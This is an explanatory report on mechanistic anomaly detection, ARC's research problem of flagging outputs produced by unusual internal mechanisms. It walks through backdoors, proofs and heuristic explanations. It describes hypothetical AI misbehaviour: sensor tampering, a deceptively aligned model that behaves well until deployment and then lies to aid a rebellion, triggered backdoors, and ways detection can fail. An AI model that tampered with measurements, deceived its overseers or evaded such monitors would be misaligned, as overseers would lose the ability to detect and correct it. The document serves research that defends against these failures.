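# Mechanistic anomaly detection and why its explanations must fail on anomalous inputs

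## What is mechanistic anomaly detection?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the AI safety research problem of flagging when a neural network produces an output by a different internal mechanism from the one it uses on data people already trust. A mechanism is the part of the network's internal computation that is responsible for a given behaviour on a given input. An output can look ordinary and still come from an unusual mechanism, which normal testing will miss. As Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, people can often check an output against a correct answer but cannot reliably tell what kind of mechanism produced it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the problem in 2022.

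The name builds on ordinary anomaly detection. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, explained the connection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan using the example of a widget factory. The owner has no description of a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good. So the owner measures every widget and rejects any that lies more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This rule needs no examples of bad widgets, but it does need measurements on which bad widgets stand out. For a capable AI system, there may be no measurements that reveal bad behavior. Xu imagines a system that has killed everyone and hacked the heartbeat sensors and cameras so that every reading still shows healthy people. No rule based only on the readings could detect this. ARC instead proposes looking for anomalies in the reasoning behind the readings.

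### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano (2022). A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what those cameras will show over the next hour. People could use the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond, by picking one after which the diamond still appears on camera. But the footage would look the same whether the diamond stayed where it is or a thief took it and rigged the cameras. The second case is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured situation good.

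A model that correctly predicts rigged footage probably represents the rigging somewhere in its internal computation. "Eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) is ARC's name for the problem of getting a model to report such information when its ordinary outputs do not reveal it. Mechanistic anomaly detection approaches this problem indirectly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from the research group EleutherAI, presents it as a way to detect untrustworthy outputs without having to extract trustworthy answers.

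Christiano observes that a diamond on camera is too specific a pattern to be an accident. It involves millions of pixels, several cameras have to agree from different angles, and the object has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. Something about the model must explain why it predicts this pattern. Suppose people collect a trusted set of data on which they believe the behaviour arises only for acceptable reasons, in this case because nobody touched the cameras. On that data, the explanation involves a real diamond, whose stable arrangement of atoms reflects light in a way that makes one frame look like the next. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, people can ask whether the same explanation still applies.

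The normal explanation for why the diamond appears on camera does not hold in a theft. Christiano describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The frames still match, but only because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even a replica correct to the last atom would break the explanation. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, but here someone caused an enormous disturbance and engineered it to leave no trace. Christiano suggests that we might as well define the diamond not having been stolen as its continuing to appear for the normal reason. This depends on the explanation failing when someone tampers, and an explanation thorough enough to cover tampering as well would not fail.

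It also depends on what kind of explanation one asks for. One explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera is that its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation. It is true but doesn't help detect tampering, because footage from a rigged camera is also part of the reality the model learned to match. A mechanistic explanation leaves out training and treats the model as a fixed set of weights (the numbers set by training). It explains why this particular computation, run on this distribution of inputs, gives this pattern of predictions. Christiano argues that such an explanation ought to exist because the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that given the weights, the model's history makes no further difference to what it computes.

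Two models with the same predictions can have different mechanistic explanations. A simple model might represent objects, including the diamond, as basic things whose properties persist. A more complex model might simulate photons and atoms, with the persistence of objects emerging only after a long calculation. Christiano does not expect anyone to be able to prove from the second model's weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are. He wants a kind of explanation weaker than a proof, but in 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of one.

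### The problem in general form

Without the vault, the problem has three ingredients. The first is a function $f$ that assigns a real number to each input. It consists of an AI model together with some property of the model's output, for example how clearly the predicted footage shows the diamond. Then there is the trusted set, written $D$, on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Finally there is a new input $x^*$. The task is to work out how much of the deviation

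$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from something new.

Suppose $f$ ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.6 on $D$, where some plans lock the vault in time and others do not. A new plan $x^*$ could reach $f(x^*) = 0.95$ in different ways. If it locks the vault unusually early, the familiar source of variation explains the whole surplus of 0.35. If it leaves the vault open and hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera, we would expect a score below 0.6 based on the familiar source of variation, which therefore explains none of the surplus.

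In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels (2024) add a stream of untrusted inputs for experiments, some normal and some anomalous. Whoever builds the detector may look at these inputs but does not know which are which, because labels would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. They also say that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

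Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual mechanisms in a model rather than unusual inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the trusted set, but a model may still process it normally. Xu gives the example of a network that has learned to add. When it is given two numbers of a familiar size, it applies the algorithm it learned, so both the input and the mechanism are normal. Two numbers larger than any in its training data are an unusual input, but the network may well apply the same algorithm to them, in which case the mechanism is still normal.

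The mechanism can also be new when the input is familiar. Xu considers a system that turns against its users with a chance of one in a billion, while its inputs come from the same distribution as before. Both are unusual in Filan's example of a system that checks the date each day and behaves well until day 50. If training stopped at day 40, then on day 50 both the date and the result of the check are ones that never occurred in training.

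A detector of unusual inputs would flag the large sums and the fiftieth day but miss the one-in-a-billion betrayal. A mechanistic detector should flag the fiftieth day and the betrayal but not the large sums. Whether it can do this depends on how coarsely one describes a mechanism. Filan objected that, at a high enough level of description, a system always waiting for its chance to take over does the same thing every day.

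### What it is meant to catch

Besides sensor tampering, the main target is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while people are testing it. Christiano imagines a network that predicts videos but really aims to increase the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately, because training eliminates inaccurate models. Once in use, it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network are active in both periods, so a list of active parts would not distinguish them. Christiano hopes that the answers vary for different reasons in each period. On the trusted set, they would vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, they would vary with the model's strategy. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC appeals to a similar intuition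 that a model's internal activity should differ systematically between trying to do a task and trying to fool its overseers.

Once a detector flags a case, developers can take the system offline and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this is sometimes not enough, either because even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic or because nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) gives two reasons why this task is easier than building an AI system that never does anything terrible. First, the detector only has to flag outputs as they occur, rather than eliminate bad behaviour beforehand. Second, it only has to flag outputs with unusual causes, without judging whether they are bad. Some flagged outputs will be harmless false positives, but the hope is that the detector will flag every bad one.

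People don't have to understand the mechanism either. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms that people can follow, and with a good enough description, they could see a model infer that the test was over. Jenner argues that detection may need much less. Suppose an automated search has found the components of a network that produce its output on the trusted set. Without anyone knowing what those components represent, a program can check whether they also account for the output on a new input. The check fails if the output depends on some other component.

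*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, also grants that deep descriptions of each mechanism may be unnecessary, but says the difficulty lies in dividing a network into separate mechanisms in the first place. Current dictionary-learning methods break a network's activity down into recurring patterns and can show which patterns are active on an input. However, they do not identify the mechanisms that the network's parameters carry out.

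### Backdoors as a test case

To test a detector, researchers need a model that they know contains two mechanisms. The simplest way to get one is to plant a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger is present. In Christiano's version, a developer trains $f$ to do some task on a clean dataset $D$ and to output large numbers on a second dataset $D^*$, whose inputs contain the trigger. The backdoor has hardly any effect on the clean data. The detector must recognise inputs on which $f$ is large because of the backdoor. Success is easy to check, and even very small models can contain a backdoor. The test becomes much harder if the defender has to commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano says that if defenders reliably succeeded under that rule, it would be real evidence that people can tell mechanisms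 apart.

Christiano distinguishes attack detection from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". In the at-rest task, the investigator must say whether a model contains a backdoor, or construct an input that triggers it, without having seen a triggered input. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, posed the problem in this form. In attack detection, the detector is given the triggered input and only has to recognise it as an attack, which Christiano expects to be "radically easier". Jenner and his collaborators also think attack detection is more tractable, and arguably sufficient, since a detector that runs on every input will be running when the trigger arrives.

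Planted backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for deception. Developers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas people worry that a scheming model would misbehave for the first time after training. One common defence against backdoors is to train the model further on trusted data in the hope that it forgets its trigger. Jenner and his collaborators point out that this works fairly well against backdoors but makes no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data in that case is the normal training data.

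Christiano therefore also proposed tests without planted anomalies. In one, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model has not learned the fact or because it represents the character as ignorant of it. Another uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors sit far apart on the grid. In the training data, whenever the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. The detector has to flag the case where two separate gliders trigger the sensors with the same timing.

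Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. With 100 cases of each kind, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the anomalous case scores higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases but doesn't set the score at which to raise an alarm, so users can't tell from it alone how many false positives they would get.

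### Who has worked on it

ARC has approached the problem mainly through theory, by trying to define what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC's most promising approach to telling mechanisms apart, which ARC hoped would help with both ELK and models that turn harmful after training.

Most of the experiments come from other groups. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements. Part of it consists of generated stories with questions, each paired with a fallible measurement and the true answer. EleutherAI's 2023 work on "quirky" language models, which are trained to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts, included an anomaly-detection experiment. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), uses many methods from the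 older field of outlier detection. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels argued for building increasingly difficult benchmarks without waiting for a definition of "reasons".

ARC has since prioritized other work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post by one of its researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and describes it as mostly on hold. The researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still believes that mechanistic explanations would let developers train a model on the causes of what they observe. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has spent little time on this lately because he expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck.

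## Why must the explanation fail on an anomalous input, and how can strictness prevent that?

In the vault example, the detector can catch a theft only if the explanation from the trusted set fails to account for the rigged footage. Detection therefore depends on what the explanation leaves out, and this leads to an argument against very strict standards of explanation:

1. The detector raises an alarm when the model shows the behaviour on a new input and the explanation does not account for it.
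2. If an explanation accounts for the behaviour on every possible input, the detector never raises an alarm, whatever mechanism is at work.
3. A strict enough standard accepts only explanations of this kind.
4. A detector that relies on such a standard therefore never raises an alarm.

Strictness means how completely an explanation must account for the model's behaviour, and on which inputs, before people accept it. The first step of the argument only describes how the detector works, and the second follows from it. The third is open to dispute, because some standards that sound strict still let useful explanations through.

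Writing for ARC in 2022, Christiano pointed out that tampering may have some probability under the training distribution even if no training example contains it. The "best" explanation of the model's behaviour would then include sensor tampering alongside the other mechanisms, so improving an explanation can make it worse at detecting tampering.

### A worked example

The following toy example is original to this report. The inputs are strings of 20 bits, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 of them. An ordinary condition $A$ holds when the first bit is 1, as it is for half the strings. The model outputs 1 when $A$ holds and also on one other string $t$, a backdoor trigger whose first bit is 0. It outputs 0 on all remaining strings. The behaviour to explain is the output of 1.

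One explanation is "the output is $A$", meaning that the model outputs 1 exactly when $A$ holds. This is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 inputs, $t$, where the explanation predicts 0 but the model outputs 1. The detector raises an alarm at this mismatch, which exposes the backdoor.

Suppose people accept an explanation only if it makes no mistakes on any input. They then have to replace "the output is $A$" with "$A$, or the input is $t$". The new explanation correctly predicts the model's output of 1 at $t$, so the detector does not flag $t$. The stricter standard removed an error rate of less than one in a million, but the detector needed that error to catch the backdoor. A standard that allowed one error per million inputs would have kept "the output is $A$".

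The same is true of the deviation from the mean that mechanistic anomaly detection tries to attribute. The model's output averages almost exactly 0.5 over all inputs, so the output at $t$ is 0.5 above the mean. "The output is $A$" predicts a value 0.5 below the mean and so accounts for none of this deviation, while "$A$, or the input is $t$" accounts for all of it.

The detector can flag $t$ only because $A$ is false there. If $A$ also held at $t$, the simpler explanation would predict an output of 1, and the detector would not flag it even though the backdoor was active. But the backdoor would then make no difference to the output, just as rigging a camera to show a diamond makes no difference to the picture while the diamond is still in place.

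The example is also simplified because both explanations describe only which outputs the model gives. A mechanistic explanation must describe how the model computes them as well. In episode 40 of his podcast, Filan (2025) interviewed Jason Gross, who works on formal proofs about neural networks. Gross imagined a network that perfectly computes the largest of several numbers. Someone could shorten its description to "it computes the maximum", which is correct but leaves out how.

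We can make the 20-bit example mechanistic by supposing that the model has two components. One checks the first bit, the other compares the whole string with $t$, and the model outputs 1 if either result is positive. The useful explanation includes only the first component, while the complete one includes both. The detector can catch the backdoor only if the explanation leaves out the second component. The same is true for real networks, although they are rarely this tidy.

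### Accuracy on the trusted set and coverage beyond it

People who call for a strict explanation may want it to match the model's behaviour very closely on the trusted set $D$, or they may want it to hold on inputs outside $D$ as well. Close accuracy on $D$ is compatible with detection as long as $D$ is clean, but requiring the explanation to hold on every input is not.

Suppose that $D$ contains every string except $t$. "The output is $A$" is then right on all 1,048,575 strings in $D$, so it passes the strictest test of accuracy on the trusted set, but it still fails at $t$. More trusted data and a lower tolerance for error on that data would not hurt detection here.

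The detector won't flag $t$ if the explanation includes the backdoor, which can happen in two ways. People can require the explanation to be correct on inputs outside $D$, including $t$. Or $D$ can already contain the trigger, so that any explanation with perfect accuracy on $D$ must include the backdoor. The table shows whether each standard accepts "the output is $A$", the explanation that exposes the backdoor.

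| Standard | $D$ does not contain $t$ | $D$ contains $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| No errors on $D$ | Yes | No |
| A small share of errors allowed on $D$ | Yes | Yes, if $t$ is rare enough in $D$ |
| No errors on any input | No | No |

If triggered cases have slipped into the trusted set, allowing some errors can help. Suppose $D$ has 10,000 cases and one of them is $t$. A standard that allows errors on 0.1% of cases allows ten errors, so an explanation that ignores the trigger can meet it. But an explanation that also ignores harmless mechanisms that are about as rare can meet it too. If five of the 10,000 cases depend on an unusual but acceptable condition, an explanation could leave that condition out, and the detector would then flag harmless cases of that type.

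It also matters whether $D$ means a finite collection of examples or the distribution that produced them. If someone draws 10,000 different strings at random, the chance that $t$ is among them is just under 1%. People could inspect all 10,000 and correctly conclude that none contains the trigger. Yet $t$ still has a probability of one in 1,048,576 under the distribution, and an explanation that describes the distribution exactly must include it, so inspecting the examples does not protect the detector. This is the situation Christiano described.

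Accuracy on $D$ allows the useful explanation but doesn't single it out. If $t$ is not in $D$, then "the output is $A$" and "$A$, or the input is $t$" match the trusted data equally well. So does "$A$, or the input is $u$" for any other string $u$ outside $D$. Something besides accuracy has to favour "the output is $A$".

In this case, a preference for short explanations would exclude $t$, since specifying it takes 20 extra bits and doesn't improve the explanation on $D$. But this works only if the anomalous mechanism is a separate addition to the normal one. A single short statement about a scheming model's goal might explain both its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal.

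An explanation must also apply to new inputs. A table listing the model's output on each member of $D$ is accurate on $D$, but has no entry for anything else. A detector that used this table would raise an alarm at every new input on which the model output 1. The explanation "The output is $A$" is useful because it is correct on ordinary new strings and wrong on the trigger. People need an explanation that generalises from the trusted set in this way, and requiring it to be correct on every input would rule it out.

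### Records, proofs and average-case accounts

The most complete explanation possible is a full record of the model's computation on every input. Such a record exists for some very small models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved statements of the form

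$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)] \geq b,$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the model answers correctly on the input $x$ and 0 if it does not. The statement means that the model's accuracy, averaged over the inputs, is at least $b$.

Their simplest method is brute-force proof, which treats the model as a black box, runs it on every possible input and uses the trace of these runs as the proof. This gives the model's exact accuracy, and it is feasible because there are 16,777,216 sequences of four such numbers. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero doesn't require looking at the model at all. Gross told Filan that brute force can also stop anywhere in between. For a perfectly accurate model, running it on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%.

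Gross and several of his collaborators consider brute-force proof infeasible for all but toy cases and inadequate for tasks such as mechanistic anomaly detection. In his talk slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross describes the brute-force explanation as completely faithful to the model but "100% useless for many applications". People cannot produce such an explanation for large models, and it does not match the intuitive idea of a mechanistic explanation. Gross attributes both faults to the explanation's length. He told Filan that brute force would take about as much computation as training GPT-4 if the model took twenty numbers instead of four.

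Strictness gives a separate reason, which would apply even with unlimited computation. A record that covers every input also covers the anomalous ones. The 151 models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average, so a typical model was wrong on roughly 13,000. The brute-force trace accounts for the wrong answers as fully as for the correct ones. If someone had planted a backdoor in one of the models, the trace would have accounted for that too. A detector that flags inputs only when the trace fails would therefore never flag anything.

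In this experiment the researchers also had no reason to separate accuracy on $D$ from coverage beyond it, because their distribution gives equal weight to every possible input and nothing lies outside it. This makes sense for measuring a model's overall performance, but people choose a trusted set to leave out the cases they are worried about.

A worst-case proof over all inputs can leave parts of the model unexplained, as long as people accept a lower value of $b$. Gross and his collaborators shorten their proofs by sorting the inputs into groups and bounding the model's worst performance in each group. They call this a "pessimal ablation", which means setting whatever they have not explained about the model to the values that would hurt its performance most. If the bound holds for those values, it holds whatever values the unexplained parts take.

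This matters for the third step of the argument, because a loose proof may leave the backdoor unexplained. In the 20-bit example, suppose someone sorts the strings by their last ten bits into 1,024 groups of 1,024, then proves that the output is $A$ throughout 1,023 of the groups and proves nothing about the group that contains $t$. This establishes that "the output is $A$" is right on at least 99.9% of inputs, but it doesn't explain the output at $t$. A detector based on this proof would raise an alarm at $t$, but also at 512 harmless strings in the same group, on which the model outputs 1 because $A$ holds. Only a proof that determines the output on every string must include the backdoor.

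Finding an exact proof would be very hard for a large model. Gross told Filan, as an analogy, that a full explanation of how a person grows would have to describe the processes of growth, and also identify every poison that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. He said interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the structure that produces a behaviour, and little on ruling out structure that would produce a different one. Someone proving an exact statement about the 20-bit model would have to rule out exceptions to "the output is $A$", and would find $t$ in the process.

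ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* also concludes that the notion of proof is "too strict" for large neural networks, but for a different reason. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, for which the proof must allow for the worst case, and these errors accumulate until the proof guarantees very little. ARC therefore objects that feasible proofs of large networks would be too loose, whereas the argument from strictness concerns tight proofs, which would leave the detector nothing to flag even if they were feasible.

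Coverage can still be useful in a proof meant for another purpose. ARC describes one hope for verification as ensuring that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, and for that, every exception matters. Gross used the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Proving this would also prove that attackers cannot run code of their choice in the browser, because such code could print a document. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out the attack.

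For the same reason, he suggested proving things about a distribution much wider than the training data, such as all sequences up to a certain length, so that it includes the dangerous cases. A developer who tried to prove that the 20-bit model outputs 1 only when $A$ holds would fail because of $t$, and so would learn about the backdoor before deployment. A mechanistic anomaly detector, by contrast, has to detect anomalies using an explanation that people have already accepted.

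An average-case account of $D$ is less demanding because it only has to describe the model well on typical trusted inputs. It may be wrong on rare ones or on inputs outside $D$. Causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that ARC considered a plausible alternative to its own notion of explanation, sets this kind of standard. The researcher states which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour, then replaces the activity of the other parts with their activity on other inputs. The explanation passes if the behaviour persists on average.

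Suppose the researcher claims that only the component checking the first bit matters in the two-component version of the 20-bit model. On a trusted set without $t$, the other component always gives a negative result, so replacing its result with one from another trusted input changes nothing, and the explanation passes. On $t$, the other component gives a positive result, and the same replacement makes it negative. The altered model then outputs 0 while the real model outputs 1, so the detector can raise an alarm.

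The transformers that find the largest of four numbers contain an anomaly that nobody planted. Gross and colleagues found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This explanation fits nearly all inputs, but the copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. That can matter when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The explanation still meets an average-case standard, but an exact standard would require a separate account of the small numbers.

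However, an average-case standard does not force anyone to leave the backdoor out. Gross pointed out to Filan that causal scrubbing always rates the explanation "the whole network" very highly. If the researcher claims that every part matters, the test has nothing to replace and the behaviour survives perfectly. This explanation would also survive at $t$. Preferring explanations with fewer parts does not solve the problem because, as Gross noted, someone could describe the network as a single part whose job is to run the whole network. A detector therefore needs a standard lenient enough to accept an incomplete explanation, and some measure of size that makes people prefer one.

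### Keeping the complete explanation and reading off the branch

One reply to the argument is that the detector could keep the complete explanation and look at which part of it applies. The explanation "$A$, or the input is $t$" has two branches. If a new input makes the model output 1, the detector can check which branch was responsible. It will be the first on nearly every such input and the second at $t$, so the detector can tell the cases apart even though the explanation accounts for the output in both.

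This works in the example as written, so a complete explanation can still be useful, though not for a detector that checks only whether the explanation succeeds. A detector that checks which branch succeeded needs a way to divide the explanation into parts and determine which are acceptable.

The division matters because the same complete explanation can be split into branches in different ways. Suppose the first branch covers strings that begin with 11, and the second covers strings that begin with 10 as well as the string $t$. Together the two branches still give the right output on every input, but the second now handles 262,144 ordinary strings in addition to the trigger. The second branch is responsible for the output on $t$, but it is also responsible in about half the cases in which the model outputs 1, so identifying the branch no longer distinguishes $t$ from ordinary inputs. Treating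 the entire model as a single branch would be even less informative.

In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano states a condition that excludes divisions like this. Choosing some of the reasons in an explanation should resemble picking terms out of a sum, rather than training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad. With that much freedom, he writes, someone could always find a set of reasons that looks good on the trusted data and also explains any given new case. The branch that combines strings beginning with 10 and the trigger breaks this condition because it attaches one hand-picked case to an unrelated rule. In the two-component model, we can use the components to find a better division, but finding such components in a large network is still an open problem.

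Even with a good division, someone has to decide which branches are acceptable. Rarity alone is not a reliable criterion, because a harmless branch can be as rare as the trigger, which accounts for only one of the 524,289 inputs on which the model outputs 1. People could instead read the explanation and judge its content. Filan described this to Gross as a hope for compact proofs, which are proofs short enough to be worth reading. If a model's output looks good, a person might learn from the proof whether it looks good because it is good or because the model is injecting them with morphine. Gross agreed and added that a compact proof would bring out the most important reasons for the output.

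Filan also worried that he might read such a proof and feel that he had learned nothing. Gross replied that a short enough proof would at least show that an explanation exists, though the explanation would still need translating from mathematics into terms a person can follow. He was optimistic that people could do this. But detection would then rely on someone understanding the explanation, so an automated check would not be enough.

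ARC's 2022 plan resembled this reply. Christiano proposed to break an effect into parts and then ask how well a subset of those parts explains a particular case. The complete explanation could include tampering, as long as the detector also tested the new case against a smaller explanation that left tampering out. If the camera feed were rigged, the smaller explanation would not account for the diamond's appearance, so the detector would raise an alarm. ARC's version therefore still needs an explanation that fails on the anomalous input, although that explanation can be part of a larger one that does not fail.

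## If proofs are too strict, what kind of explanation could serve?

A detector needs an explanation that fits the trusted set closely but fails when a different mechanism produces the model's behavior. Formal proofs have the advantage of an agreed standard of validity, but when researchers shorten proofs about small networks, the proofs establish less and less. This problem led ARC to look for a weaker kind of explanation.

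### How proofs weaken as they get shorter

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on their 151 transformers, which find the largest of four numbers. Each strategy is a program that reads a model's weights and computes an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this computation. The table gives average results for four of the strategies.

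| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Quadratic for two parts of the model | 28.3% | 2 million |

The models themselves are the same in every row. Only the share of their accuracy that the proof can establish falls.

The cubic strategy gives a much shorter proof than brute force because it checks only simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Any other sequence has four different numbers. This type of transformer must be right on such a sequence if it is right on every simple sequence that uses only numbers from that sequence and has the same largest and last numbers. The sub-cubic strategies save more work by grouping all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst about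 the group. The last strategy also avoids multiplying out the full weight matrices for two parts of the model. This saves hardly any work on models this small, but would save more on larger ones.

The proven accuracy falls because of small leftover terms that have no visible structure. How much attention the model gives each number depends on a product of several weight matrices. Almost all of this product is one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A short proof can therefore replace each matrix with its main pattern and bound the remainder. But the researchers found no short way to show that the remainders don't reinforce one another, so the proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Some strategies that relied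 on a standard approximation of this kind proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

Worst-case error bounds can quickly become much larger than the typical error. Suppose 100 unrelated errors each move a result up or down by 0.01. Most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.1. But if we can't rule out that all 100 point the same way, we have to allow for an error of 1.

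Gross and his collaborators suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. While visiting ARC, which funded their project, Gabriel Wu tried this on the same kind of model. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are, but they come with no guarantee.

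### The presumption of independence

ARC calls an explanation of this kind a heuristic explanation. It assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and people revise it when they find more. The main assumption is that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state it for two events as

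$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About one in nine numbers near 10,000 is prime. If $x$ being prime has nothing to do with $x+2$ being prime, then both are prime for about one $x$ in 85. This reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which mathematicians generally believe but nobody has proved.

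The estimate is defeasible, meaning a further argument can overturn it even if the original reasoning contained no mistake. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but together the known corrections raise it by about 30%. The same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ also gives one in 85, but noticing that one of the two numbers is always even reduces the estimate for large numbers to zero.

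A proof about twin primes would have to rule out every hidden relationship between n being prime and n + 2 being prime, whereas a heuristic estimate needs to account only for the relationships found so far. This is attractive for anomaly detection because an explanation of the model's behavior on the trusted set can leave out a backdoor without having to prove that none exists.

Christiano and his co-authors want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. An estimator always gives a number, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, that repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and that a proof that a quantity is at least zero should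 keep the estimate from going below zero. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

They deliberately left off the list the property that every valid argument improves the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose a quantity is zero because contributions of 5 and −5 cancel, and the default estimate is also zero. Pointing out only the first contribution moves the estimate from the right answer to 5. Finding more structure improves an explanation in the long run, but not necessarily at each step.

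### Carrying means and covariances through a network

Cumulant propagation is the closest the 2022 paper comes to a working method. It starts with simple statistics of the inputs and works out the same statistics for each intermediate value in turn, ending with the output. In a neural network, it does this layer by layer.

The simplest version tracks only means. Take two independent inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a computation that outputs

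$$(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2).$$

The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1. If the factors are unrelated, the mean of their product is $0 \times 1 = 0$. But both factors contain $z_2$, so they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of two quantities measures this tendency, and the exact rule for a product is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Here the covariance equals the variance of $z_2$, which is 1, so the improved estimate is $0 + 1 = 1$, the correct mean.

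Pairwise covariances are not enough for longer computations. For example, how a product of two values varies with a third depends on how all three vary together. If only covariances are tracked, the method assumes that there is no three-way relationship beyond what the pairs imply. Cumulants make this assumption precise. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and higher ones measure relationships among three or more values that smaller groupings do not account for. The method can track cumulants up to any chosen order and treat the rest as zero. Christiano and colleagues tracked covariances in small random circuits and shallow neural networks and often found the estimates much more reasonable than those from means alone, though they could not justify this formally.

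Tracking every covariance in a large network would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a version that tracks only a chosen list, which serves as the explanation. Adding an entry accounts for a relationship, and removing one restores the assumption of independence. Because the entries are separate, this form suits a detector that needs to leave out parts of an explanation.

Leaving pieces out can produce nonsense, however. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list records a covariance of 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$, but has no entry for $X$ and $Z$. The method treats the missing covariance as zero and computes

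$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2.$$

A square cannot have a negative average. A better default for the missing entry here is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives 0.42. The researchers did not know how to find such defaults efficiently in general.

### Finding a glider

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how pointing out one piece of structure can improve an explanation. Two sensors sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal of the Game of Life grid, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. Scientists observe this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the readings by filling a grid at random and simulating it, and they want to know why the pattern is so common in the model's output.

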